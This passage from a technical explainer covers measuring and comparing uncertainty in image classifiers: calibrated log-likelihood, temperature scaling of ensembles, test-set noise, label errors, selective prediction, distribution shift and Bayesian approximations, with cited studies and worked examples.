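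With too few random crops, NLL can get worse even after the temperature is refitted. With five predictions, random crops raised a deep ensemble's calibrated NLL from 0.823 to 0.855. A severe crop may cut out part of the object, and averaging over five crops may not make up for the lost information. Milder crops harmed calibration less, but severe ones could give better results after temperature scaling.

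On the much smaller CIFAR images, random crops helped single networks more than strong ensembles. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, averaging a single network's predictions over ten augmented copies of each image reduced its error rate from 5.83% to 5.35% and its NLL from 0.223 to 0.174. For a deep ensemble of ten networks, both metrics got slightly worse.

### Why calibrated members can make an underconfident ensemble

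Averaging makes predictions less confident. The averaged prediction's top probability can't be higher than the average of the members' top probabilities, and it is lower whenever the members disagree about the top class. But accuracy usually rises, so if each member's confidence already matches its accuracy, the ensemble's confidence will usually be too low.

If three networks like model B from the ten photographs, each 80% confident and right 80% of the time, make their mistakes independently, all three agree on 52% of the photographs. The ensemble is still 80% confident on those, but it is right 98% of the time. On the other 48%, one network disagrees with the other two, and the ensemble is 60% confident but right 80% of the time. The ensemble's overall NLL is 0.41, compared with 0.50 for a single network, and a temperature of about 0.31 reduces it to 0.28. Real networks share many of their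 mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller.

In 2021, Rahaman and Thiery, in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, measured this effect with ResNets on CIFAR-100:

| Prediction | Error rate | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, unscaled | 29.2% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| One network, scaled | 29.2% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Average of unscaled networks | 21.6% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Average of separately scaled networks | 21.6% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
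| Average of unscaled networks, then scaled | 21.6% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

Calibrating each network separately improved the individual networks but made their average much worse, raising its NLL from 0.782 to 0.859. Applying a temperature after averaging gave the best NLL, 0.770. All three ensembles had the same error rate, so the differences in NLL came entirely from whether and when the researchers applied a temperature.

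The unscaled ensemble did nearly as well as the best one because its members were overconfident and averaging corrected most of that. Many earlier studies used overconfident networks, which may be why deep ensembles have a reputation for good calibration. Rahaman and Thiery also tested networks trained with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. These networks are often underconfident already, and averaging made them more so. In one test on noisy images, averaging improved accuracy and NLL but raised the ECE from 6.6% to 15.1%. Scaling the average reduced the ECE to 1.7%.

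### Scaling before or after averaging

Scaling before averaging can also avoid this problem if all the networks share one temperature, chosen to minimise the NLL of their average. This temperature leaves each network slightly overconfident, and averaging then lowers the confidence to about the right level. Rahaman and Thiery found that this worked about as well as scaling after averaging. Lobacheva and colleagues also found little difference, though scaling first was slightly better in most cases.

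However, *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) points out that scaling before averaging can change the predicted class. Suppose the only classes are "cat" and "dog", and one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 while two others give it 0.30. The average is 0.52, so the ensemble predicts "cat". At a temperature of 0.5, the three probabilities become 0.997, 0.155 and 0.155, which average 0.44, so the prediction changes to "dog". Scaling after averaging avoids this problem, so it can change the NLL without affecting the error rate.

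Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared separate and shared temperatures on images, graphs, tables and text. In an ensemble of four Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, separate temperatures improved each network's calibration but worsened the ensemble's. A shared temperature worked better overall, though its benefit was often modest, and it sometimes worsened the ECE of the graph classifiers.

They also found that stopping all the networks at the epoch with the best ensemble NLL gave a lower error rate and NLL than stopping each network at its own best epoch. The networks trained for longer this way, which made each one more overconfident, but averaging their predictions compensated for the overconfidence. The best weight decay also tended to be weaker for an ensemble than for a single network. On CIFAR-10, choosing it for the ensemble reduced the NLL from 0.129 to 0.127 and left the error rate practically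 unchanged at 4.1%.

A single temperature can't tell whether the members agree. Suppose three networks all give "cat" a probability of 0.70 on one photograph, while on another they give it 0.95, 0.95 and 0.20. The average is 0.70 both times, so scaling after averaging treats the photographs identically. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, add a second fitted number to deal with this:

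p = average over m of softmax([(1 − c₂)·z̄ + c₂·zₘ] / c₁)

Here zₘ is the list of logits from network m, z̄ is the average of those lists, and c₁ is a shared temperature. The number c₂ scales the differences between the networks' logits. With c₁ = 1, setting c₂ to 2 lowers the probability for the photograph on which the networks differ from 0.70 to 0.66, and setting c₂ to 0 raises that probability to 0.82. The probability for the other photograph stays at 0.70 in both cases.

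Heiss and colleagues fit both numbers by minimising NLL on held-out data. In text classification tests with ensembles of language models, this reduced NLL by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods. In some cases, five models calibrated this way had a lower NLL than as many as 50 models with ordinary temperature scaling. These are the best results from a preliminary study, and they don't include CIFAR or ImageNet.

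### Several networks or one larger one?

Using the extra computing power to train a single larger network can produce much the same improvement. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet18 networks with a single WideResNet-18-4 on CIFAR-10. The two had nearly identical Brier scores, and they improved on a single ResNet18 by similar amounts on the same images. The larger network tended to do better than a single ResNet18 on images where the small networks disagreed.

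They also tested whether ensembles have a special advantage on unfamiliar images, using hundreds of trained models and new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For accuracy, NLL and Brier score, the relationship between a model's results on the original test set and its results on the new images was the same for ensembles and single networks. Ensembles did better on the new images, but only by as much as their better results on the original images would predict.

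This doesn't show which option makes better use of a fixed number of parameters. Lobacheva and colleagues tested that by dividing the same total among different numbers of networks. Several medium-sized networks usually had a lower calibrated NLL than one large network, even when the total number of parameters was smaller than in one standard network. Prediction took slightly longer. With four times the standard number of parameters, four VGG networks run one after another took 132 seconds on a test that took one large network 111 seconds.

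Splitting the parameters among several networks also improved accuracy for a wide range of total parameter counts, but the number of networks that gave the best accuracy was usually the same as, or smaller than, the number that gave the best NLL. Someone who chooses the split by error rate may therefore choose fewer, larger networks than someone who chooses it by NLL.

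## How large and how clean must the test set be?

On 10,000 test images, the error rates of two CIFAR-10 classifiers with about 95% accuracy must differ by roughly 0.4 percentage points before the gap is clearly larger than chance. There is no similar rule of thumb for NLL, because a handful of images can account for much of the average. Wrong labels distort both metrics, and they raise NLL most for confident models.

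### The standard error of each metric

The standard error of a score is how much it would typically vary between random test sets of the same size. For an error rate e on n images, it is

standard error = √(e(1 − e)/n)

For a CIFAR-10 model with an error rate of 4.7%, this gives √(0.047 × 0.953 / 10,000) = 0.0021, or 0.21 points. The error rate on an unlimited supply of similar images is probably within two standard errors of the measured one, between 4.3% and 5.1%. For an ImageNet model with an error rate of 23.9% on 50,000 images, the standard error is 0.19 points. This test set has five times as many images, but a measured error rate varies more when it is nearer to 50%, which cancels most of the benefit. Halving a standard error takes four times as many images.

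For NLL, the standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the losses on individual images. Those losses are very unequal. Suppose a model's results on 10,000 images are as follows:

| Share of images | Probability of correct class | Loss per image | Contribution to NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 8% | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.055 |
| 2% | 0.05 | 2.996 | 0.060 |

The NLL is 0.124, s is 0.45 and the standard error is 0.0045. The worst 2% of images account for about half of the NLL and about four fifths of the variance.

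More extreme losses make the NLL estimate less reliable. If the model gives the correct class a probability of one in a million on a single image, the loss is 13.8, which adds 0.0014 to the average over 10,000 images. If such images occur on average once in 10,000, 37% of test sets of this size contain none. In those test sets, both the NLL and its standard error are too low, with no sign of the problem in the data.

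### Comparing two models image by image

Two models tested on the same images misclassify many of the same ones. A test set with unusually many hard images raises both error rates, so the difference between them varies less from one test set to another than either rate does.

The difference between two models' error rates depends only on the images that exactly one of them gets wrong. Suppose model A makes 470 mistakes on 10,000 images and model B makes 430. They share 280 of these, which leaves 190 images that only A gets wrong and 150 that only B gets wrong. The standard error of the difference is close to the square root of 190 + 150, which is 18 mistakes or 0.18 percentage points. The gap of 0.40 points is therefore 2.2 standard errors. Treating the two scores as coming from separate test sets would give a standard error of 0.29 points, and the same gap would look like chance.

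This also gives how large a test set a comparison needs. If exactly one of the two models is wrong on a fraction r of the images, a difference of d in their error rates equals two standard errors when the number of images n is about 4r/d². With r = 3.4%, as in the example, a gap of 0.4 percentage points needs 8,500 images, 0.2 points needs 34,000 and 0.1 points needs 136,000. Even with that many images, a real difference of that size would pass the two-standard-error test only about half the time.

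In Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, Wide ResNet 32 made 17 more mistakes than ResNet 110. That gap would be significant only if one network was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 75 images. Each network made about 2,800 mistakes, so there were almost certainly far more such images.

For NLL, the method is to subtract one model's loss from the other's on every image and take the standard error of those differences. Five images are too few for a real test, but they show the effect:

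| Image | A's probability for correct class | B's probability | A's loss | B's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.051 | 0.073 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.223 | 0.288 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.916 | 1.050 | 0.134 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 3.912 | 4.200 | 0.288 |
| Average | | | 1.023 | 1.126 | 0.103 |

The standard errors of the two averages are 0.74 and 0.79, far larger than the gap between the averages. The standard error of the average difference is only 0.05.

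Pairing also prevents a single extreme loss from making the difference between two models significant by itself. If the models have the same loss on every image except one, the average difference is exactly one standard error, however large that one loss is.

For language model evaluations, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends publishing pairwise differences and their standard errors alongside each model's own score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that one error bar per model is generally not enough to judge every comparison on a leaderboard. The standard error of a difference depends on how similar the two models' mistakes are, which varies from pair to pair.

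### Retraining with a new random seed

Training starts from random weights and uses the images in random order, so the same procedure produces a different network with each random seed. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a 9-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 500 seeds. Accuracies around 90.5% were as common as those around 91.0%, so the seed alone could explain a gap of half a percentage point.

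Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, tested whether the networks with the highest test accuracy were really better. Jordan trained a similar network 60,000 times, for 64 epochs each time. Test accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. Jordan then split the test set in half. The quarter of the networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

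The explanation is that a network's mistakes on different images were almost independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one test image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and the actual share was 21.83%. Chance differences in which images a network gets right don't average out completely over 10,000 images. Jordan calculated that independent mistakes alone would produce a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.145 points, close to the 0.149 measured. On an unlimited supply of images, accuracy would vary between runs by only about 0.03 points, and the estimate for ImageNet was almost the same.

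With two classes, this variation has a simple formula. Suppose a share q of the networks assign an image to the first class, and images like it belong to that class with probability q. Jordan cites evidence that this is roughly true. The chance of a mistake is then 2q(1 − q), twice the variance between networks, which is q(1 − q). The variance of the test error between runs is therefore about e/(2n). This formula predicted the measured spread almost perfectly across 511 two-class tasks made by regrouping the CIFAR-10 classes.

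Retraining a network many times and keeping the run with the best test score is therefore pointless, at least for standard training recipes. Jordan did find real differences between runs when training was very short, when fine-tuning a large language model was unstable, and when the test images were of a different kind from the training images.

To compare two training recipes, researchers should average several runs of each. Training more networks doesn't remove the uncertainty from having only one set of 10,000 test images, and the ± figures in Ashukha and colleagues' results don't include it.

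### How many images to fit the temperature

A calibrated NLL has one more source of noise, because the temperature T is fitted on a limited number of images, n. If the model is well calibrated after scaling, the standard error of β = 1/T is about 1/√(nV), where V is the average variance of the logits under the model's own probabilities. V is also the second derivative of the NLL with respect to β. For a two-class model that always has a confidence of 0.9, V is 0.43. The table uses the earlier approximation of 1/(2n) for the expected increase in NLL from this noise.

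| Images used for fitting | Standard error of β | Expected increase in NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.0005 |
| 5,000 | 2% | 0.0001 |

One hundred images are too few to compare methods with similar scores, since many of the CIFAR-10 methods differ by 0.005 or less. A set that small may also include no mistakes, which is the case Mattei and Loureiro's remedies address. A thousand images are enough for most purposes.

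### Which metric has less noise?

A noisy metric can still be useful if good and bad models get very different scores. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured both signal and noise on 30 language-model benchmarks. They define signal as the largest gap between any two models' scores, divided by the average score, and noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few training checkpoints, also divided by the average.

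They compared each benchmark's usual metric, such as accuracy, with the NLL of the correct answer in bits per byte of the answer. They also used small models to rank 25 sets of training text, then checked how many pairs of sets kept the same order with models about seven times larger. Random rankings would agree on half the pairs.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual metric | Signal-to-noise, NLL | Pairs in same order, usual metric | Pairs in same order, NLL |
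|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| Average of all 30 | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77% | 84% |

NLL gave the better signal-to-noise ratio on almost every benchmark. The gains were largest on tasks that small models almost never complete, where accuracy stays near zero while the probability of the correct answer still rises. Image classifiers may benefit less on CIFAR-10 because they already classify most images correctly. The agreement figures compare each metric with itself at two model sizes. They show that NLL rankings are more stable, but not that they better predict which large model will answer more questions correctly.

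Ashukha and colleagues' results allow a rough version of the same calculation for images. With VGG16 on CIFAR-10, a deep ensemble's error is 1.26 points lower than a single network's, a gap about 11 times the single network's spread between runs. In calibrated NLL, the gap is 0.075, about 37 times the spread. With ResNet110, the ratios are 10 for error and 13 for NLL. The ratio is probably larger for NLL because a small change in a network can change its predicted class on a borderline image while barely changing the probabilities. These ratios account for noise from retraining but not from the choice of test images, where a few extreme losses can make NLL noisier.

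### What a wrong label costs

Suppose a two-class test set has 1% of its labels wrong, and a model identifies every object correctly. Its measured error rate is 1% whatever its confidence, but its NLL isn't fixed:

| Confidence on every image | Measured error rate | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.056 |
| 0.9999 | 1% | 0.092 |
| 0.999999 | 1% | 0.138 |

The most confident version has the worst NLL on these labels, but it would have the best on clean labels because the model is always right about the objects. Temperature scaling on similarly mislabelled images would set the confidence to 0.99, which is calibrated to the labels but underconfident about the objects.

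*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated how common label errors are. An algorithm flagged images whose labels conflicted with a model's predictions, and five crowd workers then reviewed each one. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

| Test images | Flagged | Confirmed errors | Share of all images | Workers agreed on a different label |
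|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% | 318 |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% | 1,428 |

Even the 18 CIFAR-10 images can matter for NLL. If a model gave each of their recorded labels a probability of one in a million, these images would add 0.025 to its NLL. The best ensemble in the earlier ResNet110 comparison had a total NLL of 0.112. The same images can change the error rate by at most 0.18 percentage points.

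Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall accuracy ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but on the 1,428 images with a new label, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Part of this reversal is automatic, because an answer that matches the old label cannot also match the new one, so a model that matches more old labels has fewer chances to match new ones. It is more informative that the larger networks reproduced more of the wrong labels, even though they had never seen these images. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks learn systematic labelling mistakes from the training set. They calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of relabelled images rose from 2.9% to about 9%.

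### Images with more than one right answer

Many ImageNet photographs show several of the 1,000 classes but have only one label. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, asked people to judge a list of possible labels for each doubtful image. They discarded 3,163 images that were left with no label, and kept 46,837 images with 57,553 labels. A model's answer counts as correct if it matches any of an image's labels.

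In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had trained annotators relabel all 50,000 images. The annotators could consult AI models' predictions. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that show none of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images had more than one valid label. Northcutt and colleagues had put the share of label errors closer to 20% after a closer check by experts, but they counted as errors images whose original label was one of two correct ones.

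The table gives error rates for three pairs of models under the old and new labels:

| Relabelling | Model | Error, original labels | Error, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | SimCLR | 23.44% | 17.18% |
| Beyer and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 23.90% | 17.06% |
| Beyer and colleagues | Noisy Student | 11.62% | 9.45% |
| Beyer and colleagues | BiT-L | 12.45% | 9.46% |
| Volkov and colleagues | DINOv3 | 13.51% | 12.31% |
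| Volkov and colleagues | SigLIP2 | 14.18% | 11.57% |

In the first two pairs, the new labels turn a clear lead into a tie. SimCLR and ResNet-50 swap places, but the new gap is only about 56 images. The reversal between DINOv3 and SigLIP2 is much stronger evidence, because both gaps are about three standard errors even without pairing.

SigLIP2 learned from images paired with text, while Volkov and colleagues group DINOv3 with the models that depend on ImageNet's training labels. When a photograph shows several objects, such models can learn which one the labellers tended to choose. Beyer and colleagues found an example in photographs labelled "desktop computer", most of which also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Choosing at random among the valid labels would match the original label 30% of the time, but Noisy Student matched it 71% of the time.

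A model can also lower its NLL by learning the labellers' preferences, without recognising anything more in the picture. If four labels are equally valid and a model gives each a probability of 0.25, its loss against the single recorded label is ln 4 = 1.39. A model that favours the label the labellers usually choose can have a lower average loss. One remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the valid labels before taking the logarithm, which would reduce the first model's loss to zero. All three relabelling studies rank models by accuracy, so it is still unclear how much an NLL ranking would change with cleaner labels.

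### Scoring models against the spread of human answers

Some images are too blurry for any single label to be certain. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 human judgments of the CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image. They call the result CIFAR10H. If hₖ is the share of people who chose class k, the loss on an image becomes

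−Σₖ hₖ ln pₖ

The loss against the human answers is the NLL averaged over those answers. Suppose 60% of people see a cat in a photograph and 40% see a dog, and the original label is "cat". One model gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.60, with the rest going to "dog" in both cases. Against the original label, the first model has a loss of 0.01 and the second has a loss of 0.51. Against the human answers, the losses are 1.85 and 0.67, so the second model is better.

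The same thing happened with real networks trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels:

| Network | NLL, original labels | NLL, human answers |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| PyramidNet | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Wide ResNet | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| DenseNet | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| ResNet | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| VGG | 0.26 | 0.71 |

Wide ResNet has the third-best NLL on the original labels but the best on the human answers. VGG and ResNet also swap ranks. These scores appear to use probabilities without temperature scaling, so general overconfidence could explain some of the changes in rank, and scaling might undo them.

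Peterson and colleagues also trained the networks further on part of CIFAR10H and tested them on the rest. DenseNet's NLL against the human answers was 0.32 after further training on human answers, compared with 0.59 after the same training on the original labels. Its NLL against the original labels was slightly worse after training on human answers, at 0.17 compared with 0.14.

The spread of human answers shows how often people under these conditions chose each label for a tiny picture, which isn't necessarily the true probability of each class. It reflects careless clicks as well as real ambiguity. It is a suitable standard for a model that should be unsure where people are unsure, but a verified label is better for a model that should identify the object even when people can't.

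## What does log-likelihood leave out about a model's uncertainty?

A low calibrated NLL means a model typically gives the correct class a high probability on images like those in the test set. It doesn't show which answers a user should withhold, how reliable the probabilities will be on other kinds of images, why the model is unsure, or how much of the remaining loss a better model could remove.

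### Which answers to withhold

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, as in the photo library example. The share of cases it answers is its coverage. Lowering the threshold raises the coverage, and we can plot the error rate on the answered cases against coverage. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) shows this curve for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. The model's error rate is about 5% when it answers on every image, but about 0.5% when it answers only on the 80% where it is most confident.

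They also describe two imaginary models, here called D and E, that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. D is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95. E is right 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Both divide the remaining probability equally between the other two outcomes.

| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
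| Error rate | 5% | 60% |
| NLL | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| NLL after temperature scaling | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Error rate on the most confident 40% of cases | 5% | 0% |
| Highest coverage with an error rate of 1% or less | 0% | 40% |

D has a far lower NLL than E, with or without temperature scaling. But an investor who can decline to trade could follow E whenever its confidence is 0.6 and never lose. D's confidence never changes, so it doesn't indicate which 5% of its predictions are wrong. Even the best possible remapping of E's outputs would leave an NLL of 0.42, because NLL also counts the cases the investor skips, where E's confidence is 0.4. In those cases, E's output rules out one outcome but leaves the other two equally likely.

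Galil and colleagues then compared 523 trained ImageNet classifiers. One vision transformer had an error rate of 1% at 47% coverage and 5% at 80% coverage. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, had an error rate above 5% at every coverage. A smaller transformer, ViT-B/32-SAM, made more mistakes than EfficientNet-V2-XL overall, but had an error rate below 5% at every coverage under 50%. Transformers trained in other ways did not do as well, so the training recipe mattered as well as the design.

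Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, where lower is better. The area is 0.05 for D and 0.23 for E, so it doesn't solve the investor's problem. (Galil and colleagues give 0.12 for E, but the ranking is the same.) A variant subtracts the area that a model with the same accuracy would have if it were more confident in every correct answer than in any wrong one, but the result still depends on accuracy. For two models with constant confidence and error rates of 80% and 20%, Galil and colleagues get excess areas of 0.318 and 0.178, although neither model's confidence helps identify its wrong answers. When the required error rate or coverage is known, it is better to read that point off the curve.

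### Comparing how well models detect their own mistakes

Singh and colleagues used AUROC, another common score, to study label smoothing. It measures how often a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. D scores 0.5 and E scores 1.

Ashukha and colleagues argue that scores for detecting a model's mistakes can't be compared between models. Each model makes different mistakes, so each score measures performance on a different detection problem. For example, one model may make a few subtle mistakes, while another makes many obvious ones.

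A model can have a higher AUROC than another while making more mistakes. Suppose a model classifies ten images, and only its seventh and tenth most confident answers are wrong. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 14 of the 16 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.875. A second model has the same confidence on each image but also gets the eighth and ninth wrong. Its AUROC is 1, because all its correct answers rank above its wrong ones. But it makes four mistakes instead of two, and it doesn't make fewer mistakes than the first model at any coverage.

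Galil and colleagues reply to a similar example that a real model's confidence would probably change if its answers did. They add that a perfect AUROC is valuable because users can pick out the correct answers without risk. The second point doesn't help here, because the first model gives the same six correct answers if it stops at the same place. Their data are more persuasive. Across the 523 models, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was only 0.03, and the model with the highest AUROC was the fourth most accurate, so in practice AUROC doesn't systematically favour inaccurate models.

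AUROC can still mislead in some comparisons. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested 18 methods on ImageNet, all starting from the same 50-layer ResNet. Two evidential methods had clearly the best AUROC but lower accuracy. Their advantage disappeared when the researchers measured accuracy across all levels of coverage, and when they required similar accuracy from every method. AUROC is therefore most useful for comparing models that are about equally accurate.

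Temperature scaling can also change the AUROC, because it can reorder images by confidence. Galil and colleagues found that it usually improved AUROC on ImageNet. The models that improved tended to have fitted temperatures below 1, while those with temperatures above 1 more often got worse. So the temperature with the lowest NLL is not always the best one for deciding which answers to withhold.

### Images unlike the test set

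Calibrated NLL assumes that the temperature was fitted on images of the same kind as the test images. Suppose a two-class model is right on 90% of ordinary photographs and has a confidence of 0.9 on all of them after temperature scaling. If its accuracy falls to 70% on blurred photographs but its confidence stays at 0.9, its NLL rises from 0.325 to 0.765. That is worse than the 0.693 it would get by giving each class a probability of 0.5. Refitting the temperature would lower the NLL to 0.611, but that requires labelled blurred photographs.

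The data people use a model on often differ from its training data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) give this as their reason for running a large benchmark of how such changes affect accuracy and calibration. They knew of no earlier rigorous comparison on that scale.

*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) tests many ImageNet networks on the ordinary validation images and on two other collections. ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as blur and noise to the validation images, and the paper uses the highest of its five levels. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 of the classes. The table gives the paper's figures for the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, without temperature scaling.

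| Network | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0.004 | 0.031 | 0.082 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.004 | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| ViT L-16 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.096 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.017 |

Taking square roots shows that ResNet-152's typical gap between confidence and accuracy grows from about 6 percentage points on ordinary images to 29 on renditions. A temperature fitted on ordinary images corrects only for the 6-point gap, so it would leave most of the 29-point gap. The transformer, ViT L-16, stayed well calibrated on corrupted images but not on renditions, so good calibration on one kind of altered image doesn't guarantee good calibration on another.

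ConvNeXt Tiny was better calibrated on the altered images than on the ordinary ones. The likely reason is that ConvNeXt models tend to be underconfident on ordinary images, so when accuracy fell on the altered images, it moved closer to the model's confidence. If so, a temperature fitted on ordinary images would raise the model's confidence and make its probabilities worse on the altered ones.

Milder changes may do little harm. At the lowest level of corruption, Mucsányi and colleagues found that calibration held up on ImageNet but got much worse on CIFAR-10 for some methods, including an ordinary network. AUROC also stayed almost constant on ImageNet, even when heavy corruption pushed accuracy below 25%, but on CIFAR-10 it fell along with accuracy. The researchers suggest that ImageNet's training images may be so varied that corrupted ones are less unfamiliar. The methods also ranked very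 differently on the two datasets in nine of the 13 tasks, so results about uncertainty on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to larger datasets.

Researchers who report a calibrated NLL for altered images should state which data they used to fit the temperature. If they used the altered images themselves, the score reflects a correction that most users couldn't make.

### Noise in the labels or gaps in the model's knowledge

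A model's prediction can be uncertain because the image is ambiguous, so that even a perfect model couldn't be certain of the label. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. A prediction can also be uncertain because the training data included too few similar images, which is called epistemic uncertainty. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

Heiss and colleagues compare the two to asking several doctors for a diagnosis. The doctors may all say that they can't tell, or they may each give a confident but different answer. An ensemble's averaged probabilities can be the same in both situations. Suppose two networks classify a photograph as cat or dog:

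| | Both networks unsure | Networks disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of "cat" | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.99 and 0.01 |
| Averaged probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| NLL, whichever label is correct | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Average entropy of the two predictions | 0.693 | 0.056 |
| Remainder, due to disagreement | 0 | 0.637 |

NLL uses only the averaged probability, so it is the same in both columns. The last two rows show a standard way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty when the individual predictions are available:

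entropy of the average = average entropy + disagreement

The average entropy is meant to measure ambiguity in the image, and the disagreement is meant to measure what the networks haven't learned.

In practice, the two parts of a model's uncertainty are hard to tell apart. Mucsányi and colleagues computed both for 12 methods on ImageNet and found a rank correlation across images of between 0.78 and 0.99. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training set, but the researchers estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

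They also compared the methods' uncertainty scores with disagreement among human labelers, using the labels that Beyer and colleagues collected for ImageNet. For almost all the methods, the rank correlation was between 0.37 and 0.46. The exception was a method that measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images. Its scores were unrelated to human disagreement, but they were the best at detecting corrupted images. Pairing this method with an ordinary network gave two uncertainty scores with a correlation of only 0.15.

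The feature-distance method is a promising way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, but the evidence is limited. The researchers tuned it to detect corruptions at the second of the five levels, and its advantage was gone at the third. It may have learned to recognise those corruptions rather than unfamiliar images in general.

JUCAL, the two-number correction by Heiss and colleagues, is meant only to give disagreement the right weight. The NLL on a single image doesn't depend on why the average is 0.5, but the NLL over many images can show how much weight disagreement should have. If the ensemble is wrong more often than its averages imply on images where its members disagree, giving disagreement more weight reduces the NLL.

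In a made-up example, Heiss and colleagues consider an ensemble that is slightly underconfident where training data are plentiful and overconfident where they are scarce. Correcting both faults takes two numbers instead of a single temperature. But held-out data usually come from the same source as the training data, so they contain few examples from the regions where training data are scarce. A good NLL on held-out data is therefore weak evidence that the fitted weight is right for unfamiliar inputs.

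### Does a better log-likelihood mean a better Bayesian approximation?

Several of the methods that average predictions, including variational inference and SWAG, approximate Bayesian inference. Exact inference starts with a prior distribution over a model's weights and uses Bayes' rule to update it on the training data, which gives the posterior distribution. Computing the exact posterior for a large network would take far too much computation, so researchers approximate it, and they often use test log-likelihood to judge which approximation is better.

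*Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) argues that a lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) on test data does not imply a more accurate approximation to the Bayesian posterior. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. Someone who starts with every possible bias equally likely and sees one head should, by Bayes' rule, give the next toss a 2/3 probability of heads. That forecast has an expected NLL of 0.475. A faulty calculation that gave 0.9 would be a better forecast, with an expected NLL of 0.325, even though it approximates the posterior less accurately.

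Their examples use straight-line models. In one, they fitted a line to 500 points that followed a curve. The exact posterior put the slope between −1.96 and −1.79 with 95% probability, so the line clearly sloped downward. They then ran SWAG with five different learning rates. The version with the best test log-likelihood was the furthest from the exact posterior. It scored best because its wide spread of possible lines covered more of the scattered points. But its interval for the slope ran from −4.46 to 0.74, so a researcher who chose it would no longer conclude that the slope was negative. In another example the model was correct, but there were only ten data points, and again some approximations had a better test log-likelihood than the exact posterior.

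Test log-likelihood measures how close a model's forecasts are to the process that produced the data, not how close they are to the exact posterior's forecasts. The two match only when the exact posterior's forecasts are very close to that process, which generally requires a correct model and plenty of data.

Deshpande and colleagues accept that one may care only about prediction. A Bayesian method is then just one way to get good forecasts, and arguments for using the exact posterior usually assume a correct model, which real applications don't have. Caring only about prediction makes sense for image classifiers, since hardly anyone needs to know the value of a particular weight. NLL is a reasonable way to choose between SWAG and a deep ensemble as forecasters, but it isn't evidence that the method with the lower NLL is closer to the true posterior.

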